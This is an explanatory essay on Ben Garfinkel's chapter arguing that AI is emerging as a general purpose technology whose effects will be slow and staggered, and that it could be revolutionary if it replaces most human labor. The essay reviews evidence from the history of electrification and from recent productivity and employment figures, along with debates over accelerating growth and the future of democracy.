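# Ben Garfinkel on artificial intelligence as a revolutionary technology

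## What the chapter argues

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Ben Garfinkel, Executive Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the history of earlier technologies to consider what AI may do. He concludes that AI is starting to resemble electricity and the digital computer, which changed economies, armies and politics, but slowly. He also concludes that if AI eventually does most of the work that people now do, it could bring a change comparable in depth only to the beginnings of farming and of industry.

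The text is chapter 4 of Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), which has forty-nine chapters and more than a thousand pages. It starts on page 86 and runs a little over twenty pages. Garfinkel was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and acting director of the Centre, according to a contents list for the handbook. Oxford University Press released the chapters online individually before the print edition, so library catalogs list the online edition as Bullock (2022). Citations of Garfinkel's chapter give either 2022 or 2023. Allan Dafoe, then the Centre's president, uses 2022 in the handbook's opening chapter, *AI Governance* (2022). This account of Garfinkel's argument is based on the published abstract.

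### General purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general purpose technology in 1995. According to the summary of their paper in The Economist's *The AI boom*, such a technology has three characteristics: many industries use it, it has an inherent potential to keep improving, and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that it prompts those industries to invent things of their own.

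Electricity has all three. It lit homes, drove factory machinery and made cheap aluminum possible. Generators, motors and transmission lines kept getting better for decades after the first power stations opened. Inventors who could count on a supply of current went on to develop the refrigerator, the radio and the elevator motor. The more machines run on electric motors, the more a manufacturer gains by improving the motor, and a better motor makes further machines worth designing. *AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the greatest economic effect of general purpose technologies to the secondary inventions they make possible, rather than to their direct contributions.

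A technology can matter a great deal and still not qualify. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the example of nuclear power, which too few sectors have a use for. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while adoption was spreading. Once everyone had light bulbs, the gain in output per hour remained, but growth returned to its earlier rate.

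The definition of a general purpose technology is not settled. In 2005, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar used a somewhat different test, which requires a single recognizable technology with wide use, many uses and many spillovers. *Position* (2023), a critical review of common claims about language models, reports that 24 technologies pass this test, including the wheel and the printing press. According to the review, it was hard to say whether language models also qualified, because it was too early to know their spillovers. *AI and the Economy*, published three years later, considers AI as a whole and holds that it meets all of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's conditions. Garfinkel's own wording, that AI is "beginning to emerge" as a general purpose technology, is cautious enough to be consistent with both assessments.

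### The two revolutions

A revolutionary technology, Garfinkel's second category, is one that could bring a period of change comparable to the Neolithic Revolution or the Industrial Revolution.

The Neolithic Revolution was the shift from hunting and gathering to settled farming, which began in the Near East around 10,000 BC. Foragers depended on wild plants and animals, and most lived in small groups that moved to follow their food. Farmers sowed crops and kept herds, so the same land could feed many times more people. Households, temples and rulers could store grain, and anyone with enough armed men could tax or seize it. Villages grew into towns, and several thousand years after the first harvests, states arose in Mesopotamia and Egypt with kings, priests, scribes and slaves. The change left many farmers worse off. In a number of regions, their skeletons have more signs of disease and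 poor nutrition than those of earlier foragers.

The Industrial Revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain. Until then production had depended on the muscles of people and animals, helped by firewood, wind and falling water. Food, fodder and wood all grow on land, so the amount of land in a country limited the energy that its people could use. Coal lifted that limit. British manufacturers burned it to smelt iron and to drive steam engines, and machines took over spinning, weaving and eventually a large part of all physical production. The balance of power between countries changed with it. Industrial states could turn out guns, ships and railways in quantities that agrarian empires could not match, and by 1900 a handful of them controlled most of Africa and much of Asia. (Economic historians still disagree about whether growth sped up steadily across these millennia or jumped at the two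 revolutions.)

Electricity does not meet this standard, although it changed daily life almost everywhere. The first power stations were built in societies that already burned coal, ran factories and had fast-growing cities. Electric motors let engineers lay out factories differently and let households do without servants, but they extended an existing industrial way of life. Some historians speak of a Second Industrial Revolution in the late nineteenth century, with electricity at its center, so where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention. Still, revolutions by this standard are much rarer than general purpose technologies. There have been two, compared with about two dozen general purpose technologies on Lipsey's count.

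The steam engine is a harder case because it was a general purpose technology that also contributed to a revolution, though not alone. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, identifies the essence of the First Industrial Revolution as a new method of invention, and finds that steam raised productivity only after a substantial lag. Farming was also a collection of techniques, such as sowing, herding, storage and irrigation. Garfinkel's category therefore gives one technology a role that many technologies shared in the past. This is a reason not to picture a revolution as the work of a single machine, though the problem may be smaller than it looks, because "AI" is itself a loose name for many techniques.

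### The argument, step by step

Garfinkel builds the case out of claims of different kinds, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology. This is a judgment about the present.
2. General purpose technologies such as electricity and the digital computer typically led to broad economic, military and political transformations. This is an observation about the past.
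3. Those transformations typically unfolded very gradually and in a staggered fashion, because of various frictions and barriers. This too is an observation about the past.
4. AI's effects as a general purpose technology will probably be broad, slow and staggered as well. This is a prediction, and it holds only so far as AI resembles its predecessors. Garfinkel puts it modestly: the historical examples could help people to anticipate AI's impact and think clearly about it.
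5. AI may ultimately supplant human labor in most domains. Garfinkel does not assert this. It is the condition on which the rest depends.
6. If AI does supplant human labor in most domains, it would likely set off a period of unusually profound change. This is a conditional prediction.
7. The closest analogues to such a period would be the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. This is a historical comparison, and it tells the reader how large a change Garfinkel has in mind.

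The chapter's claims about general purpose technologies can be true even if AI never replaces most human labor. AI would then be a general purpose technology like electricity and the computer, but that would not be enough to make it revolutionary, since electricity was not. The conclusion that AI would be revolutionary depends entirely on the condition that it replaces most human labor.

In the same handbook, Dafoe proposes a mechanism to explain why a general purpose technology has such broad effects. The technology lowers the cost of things people already do and makes new things possible, and both raise output. But political and social arrangements develop around the old ways of producing, so a change in production shifts wealth and power. Some workers, firms and countries lose, at least for a time. People who expect to lose may resist in ways that range from demanding minor regulation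 to revolution. Governments also want the technology for its military uses, which are hard to separate from the peaceful ones, and that makes arms control difficult.

Ding and Dafoe (2021) develop the military part of the argument in *Engines of Power*, a paper on which Garfinkel gave comments. They observe that theories of military innovation mostly deal with narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. Political scientists have said little about steam, electricity and the computer, which arguably had more profound effects on war. Ding and Dafoe call these effects "general-purpose military transformations" and think AI will plausibly cause one.

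Dafoe expects AI to bring political and economic change faster than most earlier general purpose technologies did, because AI itself is developing fast. Garfinkel emphasizes how gradual such changes have usually been. Both could be right, since change could come faster than it did with electrification and still take decades, but the two views would lead a government to prepare on different schedules. Which schedule is better depends largely on why earlier technologies took so long to produce benefits and whether AI faces the same obstacles.

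This view of AI also differs from the one that made the subject famous, which centers on superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. The Future of Humanity Institute presented the two perspectives side by side and described the general purpose technology perspective as broadly mainstream. People who take the general purpose view need not assume that AI will act as an agent with its own goals, or even that it will be very powerful. Even mundane AI could, for example, reduce workers' share of income or make surveillance cheaper. Garfinkel's route to revolutionary change partly shares this openness about what form AI will take. Its condition concerns how much human work machines take over, and many specialized systems could meet it as well as one general intelligence could.

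### How far the claims go

Garfinkel hedges at several points, which changes what would count as evidence against the chapter. He writes that AI "could" constitute a revolutionary technology, which is weaker than forecasting that it will, and the word "ultimately" leaves the date open. When he was writing, many specialists thought the date was far off. In a survey of machine learning researchers cited by Dafoe and conducted before the release of ChatGPT, the median estimates were an 8% chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years and a 22% chance within twenty. Those figures concern what machines would be able to do, and employers might take much longer to hand the work over to them.

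The two revolutions are the closest analogues that Garfinkel finds, but they may still not be very close. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) notes that the earlier revolutions began in particular sectors and regions and spread outward, whereas AI is entering almost every industry at once, all over the world, through existing digital networks. Someone using the Industrial Revolution as a template would look for a single district where AI's effects begin, as Lancashire was for industry, but there may not be one. The comparison also doesn't show whether the change would be good. Farming and industry both brought great gains and great suffering, and it is a further question whether anyone alive at the time could have steered them toward the gains.

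### Two meanings of "transformative AI"

Much of the writing on AI policy uses "transformative AI" for both of the levels that Garfinkel separates. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that some people meant a change on the scale of electricity, while others meant a more drastic one, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They proposed calling the second kind "radically transformative AI". Their paper opens with a remark by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity", which mixes the two levels.

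Formal definitions have the same problem. Dafoe quotes a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in philanthropic funding of AI research, which covers AI that could set off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe's own definition, from 2018, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Electricity arguably meets Dafoe's definition but not Karnofsky's. Dafoe and Garfinkel also use the word "revolutionary" differently. Dafoe applies it to the cumulative impact that a general purpose technology can have after several generations of improvement, while Garfinkel reserves it for something rarer.

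The confusion makes it easy to mistake evidence about one level for evidence about the other. If a hospital took ten years to reorganize its work around AI, the delay would support what Garfinkel says about general purpose technologies. But it would be little evidence about whether machines will one day do most of the work in the hospital, which the claim about a third revolution depends on.

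## Why a general purpose technology takes time to change the world

Garfinkel expects AI's effects as a general purpose technology to come slowly and at different times in different places. The best evidence for this is factories' switch from steam to electricity, because economic historians know in some detail what the owners did and when the gains came.

### The electrified factory

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s typically had one large engine, which turned an iron shaft that ran along the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Long shafts lost a lot of power to friction, so owners built compact factories several floors high and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine, regardless of the order of the work. The whole shaft had to turn even when only one lathe was in use.

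The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. They saved some fuel. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, in a single-story building with room to move materials, and assembly lines became practical. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that this way of organizing a factory took as long as thirty years to become common. At least half of American manufacturing plants had no electricity until 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating current made it practical.

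The owners had sensible reasons to wait. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine gained little by scrapping both to save fuel. Few architects, electricians or foremen knew how to design or run the new kind of plant, and they could learn only by building some. Managers who ran the old kind well also found it hard to see its faults, a problem that Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the "curse of knowledge". An owner in 1900 could have compared the running costs of steam and electric drive and concluded, correctly, that electricity saved little, but that comparison left out the new kind of factory, which hardly anyone had yet designed.

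### From factories to whole economies

Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the delay to two causes. First, an economy needs years to build up enough of the new equipment to affect the economy as a whole. Computers reached their long-run share of American business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Second, users have to develop and pay for whatever else they need to make the equipment worth having, such as new procedures, skills and chains of command, and this usually takes longer. Firms that bought large planning systems almost always spent several times as much on redesigning work and training people as on the hardware and software. The productivity benefits of a firm's computer investments peaked after about seven years.

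Online shopping followed the same course. In the late 1990s many people expected it to transform retailing, but in 1999 it made up 0.2% of American retail sales. Sellers had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and customers had to change their habits. Two decades later the share was only approaching 10%.

The way economists measure productivity can make the delay look worse. When a company pays its staff to redesign a process, statisticians count the wages as a cost but don't count the better process as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore lower than true productivity while companies are investing heavily in reorganization. The economist Larry Summers compared the path of measured productivity to the letter J, which dips before it rises.

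National figures for the United States fit this account. From 1890, as electric motors and internal combustion engines spread, output per hour grew fairly slowly for about 25 years. Growth sped up between 1915 and 1924, slowed until 1932, and then was 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. In the computer era, growth was again slow for about 25 years from 1970, then averaged 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to 2016. The two patterns look strikingly similar, partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues lined them up at the point where growth accelerated. The earlier period also included two world wars and the Great Depression.

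Steam took longer still. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but steam contributed little to British productivity growth before about 1830. Crafts also found a substantial lag for electricity, but not for information technology. If lags are getting shorter, AI's could be even shorter, though three cases are weak evidence of a trend.

### Staggered change

Industries, armies and governments change at different times because each must reorganize different things before it can use the technology well, and each has different reasons to delay.

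Railways are a military example. The first intercity steam railway opened in 1830, and by 1870 both France and Prussia had good networks, but only Prussia had reorganized its army around them. Its General Staff had officers who planned railway movements in peacetime, and when war came that year, Prussia and its German allies moved more than 400,000 men to the frontier in about three weeks. French reservists crossed the country to reach their depots and then traveled again to find their regiments, while supplies piled up at the stations.

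The political example comes from American farms. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. By the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines, and within about twenty years almost every farm had power. Electricity led the federal government to take on a new role in the countryside half a century after it had begun to change the cities.

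A national average doesn't show this unevenness. AI could transform software companies while hospitals and courts carried on much as before, and the national figures would hardly change.

### Two rival views

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Garfinkel about the pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect transformative effects to take decades, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development, early use, and the adaptation of organizations and laws, and they think something limits the speed of every stage. A model that passes the bar exam, for example, is not yet a product that lawyers can rely on. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they write that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

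They conclude from this that governments will have many chances to intervene and need not worry so much about how fast laboratories advance, since AI does good or harm when people use it. They favor resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb shocks, and policies that help AI spread, such as worker training and investment in energy. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence, partly because these would concentrate power in governments and a few companies.

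Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Garfinkel about AI's later effects. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and still regards it as normal, so Garfinkel's distinction between electricity and the Industrial Revolution matters little in this framework. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI systems, while Garfinkel leaves open the possibility that machines will replace most human labor. Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider Garfinkel's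 two claims separately.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) object to the category itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* that AI resembles a large technical system more than a general purpose technology. The historian Thomas Hughes used that term for networks such as electric power, in which generators, wires, companies, engineers and regulators all depend on one another, and the part that lags furthest behind holds up the rest. Their objection challenges the first step of Garfinkel's argument, that AI is a general purpose technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

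Recent events give the systems view some support. A factory owner could buy a motor and keep it, but someone who uses a leading AI model usually depends on distant data centers run by a few companies. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. Delays could therefore come from building the power supply as well as from customers adapting to the technology. But a technology can be both a large technical system and a general purpose technology. Electricity was Hughes's main example of the first and is also the standard example of the second. Garfinkel's prediction of slow change could therefore survive the objection, and the time construction takes would be another reason for it.

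### Is AI repeating the lag?

To find out, it helps to separate how many people use AI from how much more the economy produces as a result.

Generative AI has spread quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports, based on national surveys, that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it by late 2024. It spread at work as fast as the personal computer did, and overall faster than either the computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. But only 9% of workers used it every working day. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do.

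Spending on AI has exceeded expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Investment is even larger. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than went to canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications during their booms. At that pace, equipment shortages may delay AI's effects less than they delayed the computer's, and most of the remaining lag would come from reorganization.

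Productivity has barely responded to AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Furman also estimates that data center construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom, but these gains come from higher spending and would appear even if the data centers turned out to be useless. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

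Small-scale studies find real productivity gains from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas compares the gap between these studies and the national figures to the puzzle the economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up eight years later.

AI can be widely used and still raise productivity by an amount that is easy to miss. In slides based on the *AI as Normal Technology* essay, Narayanan estimates that generative AI is used in 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours and raises labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI makes those hours 25% more productive. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. If tasks correspond roughly to hours and the same 25% applies, output per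 hour would be about 1.4% higher than without AI. Spread over the three years since the release of ChatGPT, that is less than half a percentage point a year, and only if workers use all the time they save to produce more.

### Speeding up invention

The comparison with electricity may not hold if AI also helps people invent. Baily and colleagues distinguish general purpose technologies from inventions that make research itself more efficient, such as the microscope, and find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. Crafts thinks that AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution for this reason.

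In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development in general. A theorem doesn't raise output per hour by itself, and a new drug or material still has to go through testing and manufacturing. But factory owners waited decades partly because people had to work out how to design the new factory. If AI can help redesign the work it will do, that part of the delay could be much shorter. Obtaining permits, training staff and winning customers' trust would still take time.

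### What would tell a lag from a break

Rapid adoption with small measured gains is what an observer would have seen in the early decades of electricity and computing, so it fits Garfinkel's general purpose view. It would also fit the last years before a break from the pattern. Suppose that AI systems can help with parts of many jobs but can do few jobs from start to finish. Companies then have to rearrange their work around the systems, and gains come slowly. If the systems became reliable enough to take over whole jobs, a company could assign work to them much as it does to a new employee, with far less to rearrange, and gains could rise quickly after years of looking modest. (The figures also leave room for a duller outcome, in which the gains simply stay small.)

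Past growth is little help in choosing between these possibilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American labor productivity growth in one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next. Forecasts that assume AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies can't settle the question either. For instance, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing.

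| Figure | If AI follows the usual lag | If a break is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI does or assists | Rises by a few percentage points a year | Jumps within a year or two in many occupations |
| Time from a firm's adoption to its main productivity gain | Several years, as with computers | Months |
| Spending on redesign and training for each dollar spent on AI | Several dollars | Falls well below a dollar |
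| Established firms compared with new ones | New firms pull ahead and old ones catch up slowly | Old firms gain quickly too |
| National productivity growth | Peaks somewhere near the 2.8% a year of 1995 to 2004 | Stays far above that for years |

Several years of very high national productivity growth would be the most convincing evidence of a break, but that evidence would come last, when governments had little time left to prepare. Spending on redesign and training could fall much earlier, but it is hard to track because companies commonly leave it off their balance sheets.

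## Whether replacing human labor would be a third revolution

Garfinkel's condition for a third revolution is that AI replaces human labor in most domains. This condition matters so much because meeting it would change what production depends on. The two earlier revolutions did that too, but production still needed people to weed fields, mind looms and keep accounts, so nearly everyone had labor to sell.

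Later machines changed which workers employers wanted. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, another chapter of the Oxford handbook, Boix (2021) recounts how the first factories replaced artisans with unskilled workers, how electric motors and the assembly line raised demand for more skilled ones, and how computers raised demand for the highly educated. By Boix's figures, labor still received about 58% of American national income, down from about 64% in the postwar decades. If machines could do most human work, including most thinking, more cheaply than people can, much of labor's share would go to the machines' owners.

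Boix distinguishes two scenarios. In "quasi-automation", AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers, who gain from it. In full automation, firms employ no one, and even the highly educated lose. Garfinkel's phrase "most domains" falls somewhere between the two. If AI did nine tenths of the work of designing a bridge, an engineer who did the rest could design up to ten times as many bridges and might earn more than before. If AI could also do the last tenth more cheaply, no one would need to hire the engineer. Wages could therefore hold steady, or even rise, until late in the process, which would make the condition hard to predict.

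### How near the condition is

Payroll records give an early indication of whether employers are replacing people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They found no widespread job losses. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

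Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

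Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates are not an obvious explanation. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the labor condition would still be far from met. The evidence so far concerns entry-level hiring in some office occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and young workers' base pay has changed little.

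Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are much more dramatic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI.

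Minimal AGI would not by itself meet Garfinkel's condition, because Legg's definition leaves out physical work, such as nursing and plumbing, and doesn't require the system to be cheaper than a person. But if minimal AGI did arrive, people could no longer dismiss Garfinkel's condition as unreachable by doubting that machines can do ordinary mental work. The main remaining obstacles would be robotics, costs and the slow reorganization of firms.

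### A model of accelerating growth

If machines did most of the work, the economy might grow much faster, as it did after industrialization. Some researchers think the growth record of the last ten thousand years already points that way. Their argument uses a simple equation:

g = aY^B

Here Y is total output, g is its growth rate, a is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. This is hyperbolic growth, and it leads to infinite output in finite time.

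Suppose the first doubling of output takes 1,000 years. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 1/2^B as long.

| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | Never |
| 0.55 | 1,000 years | 683 years | 467 years | About 3,150 years |
| 1 | 1,000 years | 500 years | 250 years | 2,000 years |

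With B at 1, ten doublings take about 1,998 years and leave the economy roughly a thousand times its original size. The eleventh takes less than a year, and infinitely many more fit into the short time that remains. A real economy would hit some limit first, so the equation must eventually fail. The practical question is whether growth would speed up enormously before then.

Kremer (1993) offered a reason to expect this pattern. More people have more ideas, and once someone has had an idea, everyone can use it. When food supply limits the population, better technology lets more people live, and they have more ideas in turn. Under these assumptions, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which corresponds to a B of 1. Kremer found this broadly consistent with population estimates going back to prehistory, except in recent times, when population growth leveled off.

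In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did an earlier version of the calculation. They fitted the equation to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth had instead slowed to about 1% a year by 2020, because people in richer countries no longer have larger families as their incomes rise. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that economic growth also fell well behind the accelerating trend during the twentieth century and that the acceleration has reversed over the last fifty years.

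### Garfinkel's review of the evidence

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal review of the data, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether growth had been accelerating all along. Growth undoubtedly sped up around the Industrial Revolution. The dispute is about the period before it, because a hyperbolic trend requires farming societies to have grown faster and faster for thousands of years.

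Garfinkel found very little support for such a trend, largely because the data are so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, the estimate of B was not significantly above 0, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range is consistent with both steady growth and considerable acceleration.

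Adding modern data produces a positive B, but this is weak evidence that growth sped up over a long period. The same method would find a B above 0 even if the population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by 2% a year ever since, in which case the growth rate would have jumped only once.

Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological evidence. Researchers can estimate how a region's population changed by counting the human remains, charcoal and other material dated to each period. Many of their graphs show a sharp spurt of growth, often around the time the researchers think intensive farming began, followed by stagnation or decline. This looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth acceleration. But the method is contested, and Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the data were useless for deciding between the two views. Genetic data were even less helpful.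 A commenter pointed out that the "effective population size" geneticists estimate can fall while the actual population is growing rapidly, and Garfinkel agreed that the estimates are probably a poor guide to actual population size.

Garfinkel leaned toward a phase transition, a one-off jump from slow growth to fast growth, mainly because of what economic historians say about the Industrial Revolution, which began in one small part of the world. China had roughly thirty times Britain's population, and on Kremer's account it should have had many more ideas, but historians generally think its technology hardly advanced in the same period. Other evidence comes from modern countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, which suggests that bad institutions can hold growth down until someone removes them. Farming societies also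 had a limited supply of energy until they learned to use coal on a large scale. Garfinkel did not hold this view firmly, and considered the two accounts at least comparably plausible.

### The case for a continuous trend

Much of the review tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer's theory implies. The economist David Roodman replied that this was the wrong value to concentrate on, because any B above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, had estimated B at 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BC, using a model that lets random shocks such as epidemics alter growth. Projected from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047.

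Roodman doesn't take that date literally, since infinite output is physically impossible. Roodman interprets it to mean that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse. The model also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Roodman concluded that growth may have sped up in episodes.

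Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case in a long comment on Garfinkel's review. He first agreed that the early data are weak. Whether they show acceleration can depend on a single estimate, the world's population in AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

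Christiano still preferred the continuous trend. The main alternative, economist Robin Hanson's model, divides history into foraging, farming and industrial eras, each with exponential growth at its own steady rate. This model has about twice as many adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit the data much better, but Christiano thought it fitted the years after 1500 terribly because growth sped up over several centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. He also objected that historians' stories about distinct revolutions are partly guesswork, like the data that Garfinkel rejected.

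Garfinkel answered that a phase transition can take a few hundred years, and that growth during it need not look like the sum of two neat curves. The one-off arrival of potatoes and corn from the Americas may also have raised population growth after 1500. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the phase-transition view harder to test, because few growth records could count against a jump that can last for centuries and take almost any shape. The simpler model is easier to test, and its prediction of continued acceleration failed in the twentieth century.

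### Why another jump would need its own cause

Garfinkel's doubts about the trend are compatible with the idea that AI could bring a third revolution. A continuous trend would be a reason to expect very fast growth even without knowing anything about AI. If the trend is an illusion, anyone who predicts another jump has to say what would cause it. Farming and the switch to fossil fuels may have caused the earlier jumps. Full automation might cause the next one, and Garfinkel's chapter names the replacement of human labor as the condition for it.

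Automation could plausibly cause a third revolution because it would remove a limit on growth. A country can build more factories in a few years, but it can't produce more trained adults nearly as fast. If machines did the work, including the research, Kremer's loop would run again with machines in place of people, because an economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output and more ideas.

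Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, published a report developing this argument. It defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years. The report acknowledges that output per person in the leading economies has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Its case therefore depends on AI accelerating growth in a way that electricity and computers did not.

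In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a history of separate jumps would weaken the case for explosive growth only somewhat. Most growth models imply explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and the production of goods, regardless of how economies grew in the Bronze Age. Karnofsky also cites Hanson, who extrapolates from past jumps that the next one could lead to an economy that doubles every two weeks or faster. This projection is weak evidence because it rests on very few jumps and assumes that the next will resemble them. Garfinkel concluded more modestly that two past jumps would make another more likely than not, but would provide little evidence about when it would come.

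A jump of this kind might look gradual while it was happening. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. For years it would be too small to notice in national figures. By the time it made up a tenth of all output, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. Its growth could stall if an essential input, such as energy, land or a task only people can do, failed to keep up.

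### Democracy when no one needs workers

Replacing human labor could transform politics even without explosive economic growth. In a 2021 essay, Garfinkel argues that it could remove the conditions that made democracy common. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred years. He adds that social trends have often reversed after a few centuries, as democracy did in ancient Greece.

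The essay draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from revolt. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. A landowner could lose everything to a government that divided up the estates, but a car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as schools, because they needed educated workers. Workers gathered in cities, where they could organize strikes and protests, and armies needed millions of ordinary men, who could demand political rights in return for fighting.

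Widespread automation could reverse most of this. Strikes would be pointless if no one needed the strikers' labor, and a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a crowd. Educating people would no longer make the owners of machines richer. People who lived on welfare payments might demand a much larger share of the wealth, so the owners would have more to lose from elections. Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still exist.

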